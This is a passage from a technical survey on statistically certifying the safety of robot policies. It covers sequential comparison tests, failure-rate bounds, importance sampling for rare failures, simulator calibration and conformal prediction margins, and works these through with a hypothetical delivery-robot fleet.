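In a towel-folding experiment on a two-armed robot, one policy succeeded in 92% of 50 trials and an undertrained version in 56%. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each with the maximum number of trials set at 50, and after 23 with it set at 500. Its advantage over older sequential tests was largest in a hard case, a simulated block-stacking task with success rates of 0% and 3%. STEP needed 225 trials per policy, 32% fewer than the 329 needed by the better of two older methods. When two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, none of the methods could distinguish them.

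A success-or-failure score doesn't record how far the robot got. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, which accepts any score with fixed limits, such as the share of subtasks completed. After each pair of trials, N-SCORE multiplies a running score like the one above by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies and ξ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. On five simulated manipulation tasks, N-SCORE with partial credit needed 598 runs, compared with 1,280 for STEP, which used only success or failure, and 2,000 in the fixed plan. The savings were smaller on real robots, where N-SCORE needed 286 runs, compared with 376 for STEP and 500 in the fixed plan.

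The paper's main theorem, as written, limits the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test indicates it is better. The argument behind the theorem supports only a limit on the probability that the test indicates the new policy is better, given that it is no better.

Neither method produces a failure bound. Version 4.3 can be better than 4.2 even when both are unsafe. Partial credit also needs care in safety work, because a delivery robot that hits someone after covering 90% of its route could score 0.9.

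### Recent certification protocols

CORE-RL, an October 2026 procedure by GS and colleagues, certifies a single policy. They trained four policies on each of three simulated tasks from a safety benchmark and ran 10,000 episodes for each combination of policy and noise setting. A policy passes if its Clopper–Pearson bound is at most 5%. The 90% confidence level covers all nine noise settings together, so each setting gets a ninth of the 10% error allowance.

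Without added noise, only two of the twelve policies passed. A policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of episodes, which was below the limit, but it did not pass because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%. Even a little noise reduced the range of conditions under which policies could be certified. On a navigation task, the best policy failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and in 25% when its observations had random errors of up to about 5% of each reading's range.

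The results also depend heavily on how much unsafe behaviour an episode may contain before it counts as a failure. The main experiments allow a total safety cost of 100. At that limit, the best walking policy under adversarial noise had an average bound of 3% across the grid. At a limit of 25, which the policy's developers had used in training, the same recorded behaviour gave an average bound of 80%.

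Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues study policies that learn from human demonstrations, which engineers often have to test on real hardware. They tighten the Clopper–Pearson bound by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This makes the confidence level exact, whereas the ordinary bound is usually somewhat cautious. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the ordinary 95% lower limit on the success rate is 86.1%, and a random draw of 0.5 raises it to 89.1%. But two teams with identical results can report different limits, and when every trial succeeds, the draw has a one-in-twenty chance of putting the limit at 100%. The method is valid over many tests, but the ordinary bound seems the better choice for a certificate that a city official has to trust.

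Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues also bound the whole distribution of a graded result. The delivery company could record the closest distance to a pedestrian on each trip, then bound the share of trips that come closer than each possible distance, with all the bounds holding at once. Covering every distance makes the bounds looser. If the robot came within 30 centimetres of someone on 2 of 1,000 trips, and the company had chosen that distance in advance, the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound would be 0.63%. The simplest bound that covers all distances adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed share at each distance, which gives 4.1% here. They use a tighter version, but for rare failures a threshold chosen in advance is usually more informative.

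### Guarantees for new tasks

A certificate for new districts involves sampling both the districts and the trips within each. Schnitzer and colleagues first compute a lower bound on the policy's performance in every sampled task (here, a district), at a very high confidence level. They then count the tasks whose lower bound falls below the required performance. Finally, they treat these tasks as failures and calculate a bound for the next task, allowing for a few of the individual bounds to be wrong.

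In the experiments, the overall confidence was 99%, and each task's own bound held with 99.99% confidence. A grid-world test used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each. The guarantees held in every environment when checked against estimates from 10 million runs.

A simpler version of the calculation shows how many test trips the fleet would need. In the earlier example, the company wants to claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of new districts have a trip success rate of at least 99%. It can allot half of the 5% chance of error to the choice of districts and half to the trips. If every sampled district passes, 36 districts are enough, because 0.9³⁶ is below 2.5%. Each district then needs 724 trips without a failure, which makes 26,064 in total. The full method requires less because it allows some districts to miss the target.

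This certificate describes how the robot will do over many trips in a new district, but it gives a much weaker guarantee for the first trip there. Up to 10% of districts may be arbitrarily bad, so the probability of failure on a single trip in a random new district could be as high as 10.9%. To bound that probability directly at 1%, the company would need one trip without a failure in each of 299 randomly chosen districts. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend the single-episode guarantee where even one failure is unacceptable, and the task-level guarantee where a robot will work in one place for a long time and occasional failures are tolerable.

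### Errors that make the bound false

Correlated runs are probably the most common problem. Suppose one street in ten is bad, and the robot fails on 10% of its trips along bad streets and never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is then 1%. The company picks ten streets at random and makes 300 trips on each. The chance that none of the ten is bad is 35%. In that case all 3,000 trips succeed and the formula gives a bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. More trips on the same streets would lower the bound further without making it more accurate.

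Trials can also depend on each other when a robot works without resets. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory jobs, each job starts from the state the previous one left behind, so the benchmark treats a whole run as one observation unless the analysis models the dependence between jobs. Sequential tests must also account for this dependence. For claims about objects a robot has never handled, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* likewise counts each object, rather than each attempt, as one observation.

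Even careful resets can produce scenes that are too similar. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues tested a spill-cleaning policy five times from each of ten starting arrangements. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, as in training, but in 28% with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. No number of trials with the white towel would have revealed this weakness. The delivery company should draw its test routes, times and weather at random from the conditions it wants to certify, instead of sending the robot past the same parked van every morning.

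Using the same data to choose the best of several policies and to certify it also invalidates the bound. If ten candidates each fail on slightly more than 1% of trips and the company tests each for 299 trips, at least one has about a 40% chance of finishing without a failure. Vincent and colleagues show that the bounds need a correction for the number of candidates, even when the company reports only the winner. Dividing δ by ten makes this correction, but raises the requirement to 528 clean trips per candidate. Choosing the winner from the first set of trips and then certifying it with 299 new ones takes fewer trips.

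When the company wants a full ranking, AnyRank limits the probability that the order contains any error. It concentrates trials on policies that are hard to tell apart, and shifts the allowed error probability from comparisons already decided to those still undecided. Badithela and colleagues report that it needs up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier methods with the same error guarantee. The top-ranked policy still needs its own test against the failure bound.

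## Estimating rare failures in simulation

Simulated trips cost little and injure nobody. The company can run thousands at once and stage situations that are too dangerous to try on a pavement. But a simulated trip provides no more statistical information than a real one, so verifying the target of one serious contact in ten years still takes about 11 million trips without a failure. At real-time speed on 1,000 processors, those trips take nearly four months for each software version.

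Estimating a failure rate takes even more runs than a clean test. If the robot fails with probability p on each run, the first failure takes 1/p runs on average, and after k failures the estimate typically has a relative error of about 1/√k. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, one failure takes about 10,000 runs, and the hundred failures needed for an error of about 10% take about a million. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed number of randomly chosen runs produces fewer failures as a policy improves.

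### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for this. Let x stand for everything random in a trip, such as the weather and what each pedestrian does. Let P(x) be the probability of x on real pavements and Q(x) its probability in the simulator. The estimate from N runs is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), with w(x) = P(x)/Q(x),

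where F is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it doesn't. A situation that the simulator produces 500 times too often counts as 1/500 of a run. The estimate is correct on average as long as every possible failure has some chance of appearing in the simulator.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on 1 trip in 1,000. The robot hits the child in 2% of these cases and never fails otherwise, so p is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Plain simulation needs about 5 million runs to estimate p with a 10% error. If we instead do 10,000 runs and include the child in half of them, we will see about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, again with an error of about 10% but with 500 times fewer runs.

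Speedups are usually smaller when engineers don't know in advance which conditions are dangerous. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested a complete driving system, including its learned perception, in simulated highway traffic. Their adaptive form of importance sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than plain simulation.

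Failure probabilities are harder to estimate for long trips, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios P/Q for every random choice in it. If each of a trip's 90 ten-second windows contributes a factor of 1.1, the weight is above 5,000, and one failure with that weight can outweigh the rest of the data. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) say existing methods don't scale to long runs with many variables. Their method learns which disturbances to favour in each state, and on four test systems it gave more accurate estimates than plain simulation and older forms of importance sampling.

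### When the search misses a failure mode

Suppose low sun also blinds the delivery robot's camera, causing it to hit someone on 1 in 10,000 ordinary trips. The true failure rate is then 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, six times the earlier figure. The company doesn't know about this problem and still includes the child in half of its 10,000 runs. There is a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary runs ends in a failure, in which case the company reports 2 × 10⁻⁵ with an apparent error of 10%. If one sun-related failure occurs, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The method is correct on average only because occasional large overestimates balance frequent underestimates.

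Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that an estimated failure probability can be too low while its apparent error is small, even with large samples. They demonstrated this on a problem with two variables and two separate failure regions. A common search method that fits a single bell curve to the failures found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, while the apparent error was mostly below 5%. Fitting two bell curves corrected the estimates, but an engineer testing a black-box robot doesn't know how many to fit.

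### Aiming for an upper bound

According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), rare-event simulation usually produces a point estimate or an interval that is valid only for very large samples, so a certificate still requires a bound that holds for the actual number of runs.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive such a bound. They draw a fixed share of the runs from the real distribution P, which ensures that no weight exceeds a known maximum W. If the share is one half, W is 2. With confidence 1 − δ,

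p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. For the 10,000 runs with the child, the 95% bound comes to 0.17%, almost ninety times the estimate. Nearly all of this is the last term, which stays large however well the company chooses the dangerous conditions. Some caution is justified, since 5,000 ordinary runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.05% on ordinary trips.

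The number of runs therefore remains on the order of 1/ε. In the example, certifying a rate twice the true one takes almost 900,000 runs with this formula, but typically about 300,000 with plain simulation and a Clopper–Pearson bound. Importance sampling helps when the company wants a bound very close to the true rate. In a test with a million runs on a simulated quadrotor, where the true rate was about 1.37%, Dietrich and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation.

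To do much better, engineers have to assume something about which conditions cause failures. Arief and colleagues assume that making a dangerous condition more extreme never makes it safe. Under this assumption, a robot that avoids someone who steps out quickly on wet paving must also avoid anyone who steps out more slowly on drier paving. For each safe run in a first batch, the method therefore counts all milder conditions as safe, and it treats all remaining conditions as possible failures. A neural network simplifies the boundary of this region of possible failures without cutting off any of it. An optimisation program then finds the most likely conditions in each part of the region, and a second batch of runs concentrates on all of them.

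Because the region contains every true failure, its probability is an upper limit on p, apart from sampling error. The number of runs no longer grows in proportion to 1/p, and all the bounds in the two-variable test were valid. The assumption is plausible for braking distances, but much less so for a perception network, which might detect people at noon and under street lamps yet miss them at dusk.

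### Learned traffic models

So far P, the real frequency of each situation, has been treated as known, but in practice engineers have to estimate it from data. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit a traffic model to recorded human driving. The recordings contain too few crashes for the model to learn how often they happen, so the simulated drivers also occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle. The team adjusts the frequency of these lapses until the mix of crashes matches official statistics. At critical moments, the simulator changes the behaviour of only the vehicle most likely to hit the car under test. The other vehicles behave normally, so they do not change the weight.

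In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team applied this method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. About 3,500 simulated laps of a test town gave an estimate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and the developers then fixed it.

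The car crashed about once every 330 miles, so plain simulation would have worked too, and the result doesn't show how the method performs on a car that rarely crashes. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's records, but this is weak evidence of realism because the team had tuned the model to crash statistics. The team also gave the car the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out perception errors.

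### Learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network that replaces the simulator. It generates the next camera images from the robot's actions, so nobody has to build the scene by hand. Researchers mostly use these models to rank policies, and the models work well for this. The rankings from *RoboWorld* (2026) closely matched a real-world leaderboard of eight policies, with a correlation of 0.989 between the scores.

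Failure rates are harder to estimate accurately. Policies scored slightly higher in the model from *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) than on real robots. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause of such overestimates: world models may show a successful grasp after the robot has missed the object. Extra training on this problem reduced the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. In *PrimeSim* (2026), the average error across eight policies was 2.8 points. Both comparisons used a physics simulator as the reference, so the error relative to reality could be larger.

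An error of 2.8 percentage points is 28 times a failure bound of 0.1%. Good agreement on past policies also may not carry over to the next one. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a new controller may reach situations the model hasn't seen, or exploit the model's mistakes.

### Correcting the simulator with real runs

A biased simulator can still be useful if the company measures the bias. It runs some trips both on the street and in simulation, under matching conditions, and many more in simulation only. The corrected estimate is

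average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

If the robot succeeds on 98% of simulated trips, but its success rate in the paired trips is 3 percentage points lower on the street than in simulation, the corrected estimate is 95%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) combines it with a confidence interval that is valid for small samples, and calls the result SureSim.

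They tested it on a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to handle other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The arm tried each of 60 objects from five starting positions, both in reality and in simulation, and up to 700 further objects in simulation only. Combining the real and simulated attempts gave a 90% interval for the arm's average score that was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real attempts alone. This saved over 25% of the real trials, since matching that width with real tests alone would have taken roughly 80 objects, or about 100 more attempts.

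The saving depends on how well simulation predicts individual results. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for a second, for which the saving was about 20%. With only easier starting positions, the second policy's correlation fell to about zero and simulation brought no benefit. The guarantee also requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same distribution as the real ones. This was only approximately true, because the simulated objects came from a separate library of 3D models.

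Pairing simulated trips with real ones still requires many real trips when failures are rare. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the probability that the robot fails on the street but succeeds in the matching simulation. If this happens in none of n paired trips, the 95% upper bound on that probability is about 3/n. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 real trips, as many as the company would need without a simulator.

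### Carrying the result over to the road

Before a company relies on a simulated failure probability on the road, it needs a certified bound on the difference between the simulated and real failure rates for that robot in its operating conditions. The bound must cover simulation errors in how often situations occur, how people react to the robot and what its sensors record. Realistic images and a correct ranking of policies don't establish this bound.

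Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a check of this kind called Risk Estimation Fidelity. A simulator passes if, at a chosen confidence level, its estimated failure rate is within a chosen margin of the estimate from real tests. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations, a rate of 3.4%, and the simulator gives 45 in 2,000, or 2.25%. These results don't establish with 95% confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, so the simulator fails. It still fails with twice as many simulated runs, but passes after the engineers improve it and its estimate rises to 2.9%.

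The engineers then run 50,000 simulations and estimate that the simulated failure rate is between 2.7% and 3.0%. Widening this range by the 2-point allowance on each side gives 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate, with 90% confidence. The 500 real tests alone give 2.1% to 4.7%, using the same kind of approximation. The simulations add nothing in this example because the allowance for the simulator's error is larger than the uncertainty from the real tests alone. Zhao and colleagues say that a smaller allowance would make the result more useful, and that their normal approximation breaks down when failures are very rare.

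### The dispute over scenario-based testing

Much of the car industry tests vehicles in predefined scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a child crossing. Zhao and colleagues object that this practice has no statistical rule for when to stop, and that a vehicle can pass every scenario without anyone knowing its remaining risk. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so finding and fixing them would hardly have improved reliability.

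If all the failures lie in one of n scenarios and testers divide their effort equally among the scenarios, the faster method depends on how common that scenario is in real driving. Scenario testing finds the fault sooner when the scenario makes up much less than 1/n of real driving, and random driving finds it sooner when the scenario makes up much more.

Researchers usually respond by weighting the scenarios. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies each scenario's crash probability by the crash's severity and the scenario's frequency, then sums the results over the operating conditions. The frequencies come from recorded driving, and the total can have a confidence interval. Liu and colleagues agree that predetermined scenarios alone are insufficient, and use their traffic simulation to estimate an overall crash rate alongside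 a scenario test.

Their scenario test illustrates the original objection. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the test's 14 parts, and each pass comes with a confidence level. To calculate it, they assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and in their worked example they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The confidence level describes how thoroughly the cases cover the scenario, and it bounds the failure probability only if the assumption is true.

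In principle, weighting answers the objection only for situations on the list. If the delivery company's scenarios cover 99.9% of trips, the robot might fail on all the other trips, so the company cannot certify a failure bound below 0.1% without separate evidence about those trips.

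## Calibrating learned predictors with conformal prediction

Engineers can use conformal prediction to calculate how much room a robot should leave around a pedestrian, based on the pedestrian predictor's past errors. Testing the whole robot shows how often it fails but doesn't give this distance. Conformal prediction works with any predictor, but a poor one leads to a margin so wide that the robot can hardly move.

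### The procedure

In split conformal prediction, the usual version, the engineers split their recordings into one part for training the predictor and another for calibrating it. Suppose the predictor estimates, twice a second, the path that each nearby pedestrian will take over the next three seconds. The engineers then proceed as follows:

1. They choose an error score for a trip. Here it is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions of any pedestrian at any moment of the trip.
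2. They compute this score for n recorded trips that they kept out of training.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the margin, q.
4. They program the robot to stay at least q away from every predicted position, in addition to the space that the robot and the pedestrian take up.

With 199 calibration trips and α at 5%, k is 190, so the margin is the tenth largest error. If that error is 0.8 metres, then on at least 95% of new trips, on average, every pedestrian will always be within 0.8 metres of their predicted position.

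Like test trips, calibration trips need an independent measurement of where people were.

### Why the margin holds

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the unknown score of the next trip. If the n + 1 trips are exchangeable, the next trip's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, from smallest to largest. It is no larger than q exactly when it is among the k smallest. Therefore

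P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

This equation assumes no two scores are equal. Ties can only raise the probability, as Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. The engineers must fix the predictor and the score before they look at the calibration data. If they train the predictor on the calibration trips, its errors on those trips will probably be smaller than on new ones, and the margin will be too narrow.

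The margin is finite only if k is at most n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. An α of 5% therefore needs at least 19 calibration trips, and an α of 0.1% needs at least 999. With the minimum number of trips, the margin equals the largest error in the data, so a single pedestrian tripping over a kerb could determine how much room the robot gives everyone. Setting α to the fleet's limit of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ serious contacts per trip would require 3.7 million calibration trips, or about ten years of operation.

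### The guarantee for one calibration set

The rank argument gives a marginal guarantee, which averages over possible calibration sets, so the miss rate for the company's one set can still be above α. If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, the share of new trips that the margin covers follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With 199 calibration trips and α at 5%, this share has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The margin fails on more than 5% of new trips for about 46% of the calibration sets the company might have drawn.

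A two-level certificate follows from a counting argument. Let ε be the largest miss rate the company will accept, where a miss is a trip whose score is above the margin. Let s be the score that a new trip exceeds with probability exactly ε. The margin is too narrow if q is below s, which happens only when at most n − k of the calibration scores are above s. Each score is above s with probability ε, so

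P_data ( true miss rate > ε ) = P( Binomial(n, ε) ≤ n − k ).

The company chooses k large enough to make this probability at most δ. The calculation is the same as for the Clopper–Pearson bound, with misses in place of failures. With 199 trips, a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence requires k = 195, so the margin becomes the fifth-largest error instead of the tenth. If the company keeps the narrower margin, it can claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is at most 7.8%.

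| Limit on misses | Fewest calibration trips, if the limit holds on average over calibration sets | Fewest calibration trips, if it must hold with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The last column is identical to the zero-failure rule for testing a finished robot, so calibration doesn't save any trips, but it can make them safer and more useful. If pedestrians behave the same way whether or not the robot is there, engineers can record them from a hand-pushed cart, with no risk of a collision, and use the recordings with any planner. Calibration also gives a robot with a mediocre predictor a wider margin, whereas a test of the finished robot can only pass or fail it.

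### Why the score must cover a whole trip

Treating each of a trip's 90 ten-second windows as a separate case turns 199 trips into 17,910 cases, but the resulting guarantee applies only to a single window. The risk still builds up over a trip, as it does with a failure bound per window. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* that ten independent windows, each with 90% coverage, have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of at least one miss. For 90 such windows, the chance is 99.99%.

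They also measured the difference on recordings of a simulated task in which a person steers a pusher to move a T-shaped block. A learned model forecasts the block's movement over the next eight commands. The controller may carry out commands only as far ahead as the calibrated error bound stays within a tolerance, and must then take a new observation. With α at 10%, calibrating on the 877 separate windows in 60 episodes allowed an average of 6.92 commands at a time, and the forecast error exceeded the tolerance in 29 of 60 test episodes. Calibrating on the largest error in each of the same 60 episodes allowed an average of 4.03 commands at a time, and the error exceeded the tolerance in 4 test episodes.

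Recordings of a real pusher moving a rectangular block gave a similar result. With a tolerance of 2 millimetres, the error was too large in 22 of 60 test episodes after calibration on windows, and in 5 after calibration on episodes. With a tolerance of 1 millimetre, calibration on episodes produced no violations, but only because the controller was never allowed to carry out a command.

The company could also cover the whole trip with a union bound over the windows. To keep the chance of a miss anywhere on the trip to at most 5%, it would calibrate each of the 90 windows at 5%/90, or about 0.056%. That takes at least 1,799 trips, compared with 19 for the largest error per trip. The union bound also adds up the windows' miss rates as if every miss happened on a different trip, whereas the largest-error score counts a trip with several misses only once.

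When the margin is based on the largest error in a trip, the moment that is hardest to predict determines the margin for all the others. Predictions three seconds ahead are usually much worse than predictions half a second ahead, so a single margin is too wide for the near future. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each error by σ, its typical size for that look-ahead time and situation. They then calibrate on the largest ratio from each trip to get q, and use q × σ as the margin. If typical errors are 0.1 metres at half a second and 0.6 metres at three seconds, and q is 2, the margins are 0.2 and 1.2 metres.

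The estimate of σ has to come from data outside the calibration set. The guarantee holds even if the estimate is inaccurate, but a bad estimate makes the margins wider than necessary. Li and colleagues compared a σ that depended only on the look-ahead time with a learned one that also depended on the positions of the pusher and block. The learned version raised the average number of commands from 3.00 to 4.03 with the T-shaped block but lowered it from 5.00 to 4.51 with the rectangle.

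### From the margin to a safe path

Suppose the robot touches a pedestrian when their centres are 0.7 metres apart. If the planner keeps the robot's centre at least 0.7 + q metres from a predicted position, and the pedestrian is within q metres of that position, the two cannot touch. With q at 0.8, the robot must stay at least 1.5 metres from the predicted centre of every pedestrian, so on a pavement two metres wide it would often have to stop and wait. Because the score covers every prediction made during the trip, the robot can replan any number of times without weakening the guarantee.

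The same reasoning applies to errors in the robot's motion model. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, score each planning problem by the largest gap between the planned path and the path the robot takes. They enlarge every obstacle by q and shrink the goal area by q, so a robot that stays within q of a plan for this tightened problem avoids the real obstacles and ends in the real goal area. Any plan that solves the tightened problem therefore works on the real robot with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over planning problems.

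The method was tested in simulation on a car that drove 5% to 20% slower than its model predicted and on a quadrotor with a learned model and random disturbances. Each system had 100 calibration problems and 100 test problems, with α between 10% and 70%. At every α, the robots stayed within the margin more often than required. At an α of 10%, the quadrotor completed every task for which the planner found a plan. When the planner ignored the model's errors, the quadrotor completed about 55% of tasks.

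These completion rates exclude problems for which the planner found no path between the enlarged obstacles. The guarantee limits plan failures to a fraction α of all problems, so if α is 10% and the planner finds a plan for 80% of problems, up to 12.5% of its plans could fail. The proof also uses the largest gap over every possible plan for a problem, whereas the experiments estimated that gap from ten plans.

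### What else safety requires

Prediction coverage implies safety only under further assumptions, which *Certify, Then Select* sets out for robots that must avoid a moving hazard such as a pedestrian. The robot samples several short action sequences from a learned policy and executes one that passes a check with calibrated margins. The probability of entering the unsafe region is then at most α plus the probability that the robot's own motion error uses up the remaining room. The company could calibrate both errors, for example at 4% for the pedestrians and 1% for the robot, and leave room for both in its plans.

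The theorem requires that the robot not affect the hazard's behavior, but pedestrians react to the robot. Some step aside, and some children come closer to look. A new margin changes how the robot drives, which changes how people walk, so the calibration trips may no longer resemble the trips in use. Li and colleagues found a similar effect when a controller's own actions determined the situations it encountered. They calibrated at an α of 10% on human demonstrations and then let an automatic policy steer the simulated pusher. The forecast error exceeded the tolerance in 15 of 60 runs. After they recalibrated on 48 runs of the policy itself, the error exceeded the tolerance in only 2 of 60 runs, but the controller had to request new commands from the policy nearly twice as often. The company should likewise calibrate on trips that the robot drives itself, and repeat the check after changing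 the margin.

The robot also needs a safe action when no plan satisfies the margins. In simulated tests of *Certify, Then Select* with a crossing pedestrian, the robot braked in such cases. No contact occurred during a step that had passed the check, but there were 50 contacts after the robot had stopped. Some engineers accept these contacts because they consider a robot passively safe if it has stopped before contact. The fleet's claim covers any contact with a person, regardless of fault, so all 50 would be failures.

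Perception errors are harder to include. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrate a map that the robot builds as it moves. Each cell of the map gets a set of possible labels, such as tree or car, and the robot keeps the largest distance that any label in the set requires. What the robot sees depends on its route, so they score each calibration environment by the worst error over all cells, times and paths. The guarantee then holds whichever route the planner chooses, although in practice they compute the score from a limited number of paths.

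Their guarantee covers wrong labels but not missing measurements. They assume the sensor covers all directions and registers every object within range, and the planner treats anything the sensor misses as free space. A similar failure occurs for the delivery robot when its perception network never detects a pedestrian. The predictor makes no prediction for this person, so there is nothing to put a margin around. The company has to include such cases in the error score or certify perception separately.

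### Control from camera images

Some robots plan directly from images, without estimating the positions of objects. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) certifies controllers for such robots. One neural network turns recent images into a list of 10 to 24 numbers, and a learned world model predicts how these numbers change after each action. The planner calculates a tube around its planned sequence. If the prediction errors stay within the calibrated limit, this tube contains every course the system could take. The planner keeps the whole tube out of the states that a separate classifier marks as forbidden.

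Their score is the prediction error of a single step, so they use a union bound and divide α by the number of steps in the plan. This takes a lot of data, and they calibrated on between 40,000 and 100,000 recorded steps per task. They set α to 10% for a two-jointed arm and for a robot carrying a cube, and to 40% for two arms moving a rope.

In 35 simulated tests per task, the planner with tubes never broke the safety rule on the arm and rope tasks, and broke it twice on the cube task. Without tubes, the same planner obeyed the rule in every arm test but in only about 69% of rope tests and 31% of cube tests. Thirty-five tests are too few to confirm the 10% level for the cube, because with two violations the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 17%.

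Nath and colleagues calibrated on steps from the same runs they used to train the world model, so the model's errors on new runs may be larger. Steps within a run are also correlated, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of steps. The theorem covers only one plan of 5 or 10 steps, whereas the recorded rope runs average about 80 steps. Adding up an α of 40% over eight ten-step plans gives more than 100%, so there is no guarantee for a whole run. The tests are therefore better evidence of safety on the rope task than the certificate is.

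### Capability bounds for modular robots

*Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* calibrates predictions of how well a robot can move. The robots consist of small wheeled modules that can dock to form a larger robot and separate. A module with a weak wheel can go unnoticed while its neighbours pull it along, then fail when it has to work alone. The robot therefore needs to predict what each possible configuration can do before it docks or separates.

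The team makes a 12-second test drive, and a neural network uses it to estimate the condition of each module. A simulator then predicts how well each possible configuration would move in ten directions and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. With about 20 configurations, an episode has roughly 200 predictions. Each overestimate is divided by its prediction's uncertainty, and the largest result is the episode's score. With 100 calibration episodes and α at 10%, the margin is the tenth largest score. The method multiplies the margin by each prediction's uncertainty and subtracts the result from the prediction to get a lower bound on capability. With probability at least 90%, all the bounds in an episode hold together, so the planner can pick the configuration that looks best without losing the guarantee.

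At least one bound was too high in 12.5% of the 1,050 test episodes, above the 10% level. This doesn't mean the method failed, because with 100 calibration episodes the true miss rate has a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points across calibration sets. By the binomial formula, a margin calibrated on 100 episodes has a miss rate of at most about 15% with 95% confidence.

Most bounds that were too high did not change a decision, so only 0.95% of episodes included an unsafe commitment, in which the robot approved a configuration for a job it couldn't do. The same should be true of pedestrian predictions, since a large error on the far side of the street is usually harmless. The certificate was also less cautious than the best earlier method. It approved 72.8% of the modules that could still do a job alone despite a faulty wheel, while the earlier method approved 51.8%.

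In a further test, the simulated motors behaved differently from the model. When the difference was largest, physics predictions without a margin led to an unsafe commitment in 34.5% of episodes, compared with 1.2% with a calibrated margin. However, the version with the margin approved few of the capable configurations, which the paper attributes to a probable construction error. All the results come from simulation, and the researchers shortened the list of calibration episodes after they had its labels. A second run with twenty times as many calibration episodes was under way when the paper appeared, and would reduce the standard deviation of the miss rate to about 0.7 percentage points.

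### Rare, dangerous situations

Average coverage can hide dangerous situations, just as an average failure rate can. If one trip in a hundred passes a school at closing time and α is 5%, the margin could fail on all of those trips without violating the coverage guarantee. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't hold separately for rare episodes in which something blocks the view. Natraj and colleagues likewise say that theirs doesn't apply to each task individually.

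Margins that grow with the expected error σ make the robot leave more room when a crowd makes prediction difficult. They help only to the extent that the estimate of σ is accurate, and a predictor trained on few examples of running children may also underestimate its error for them.

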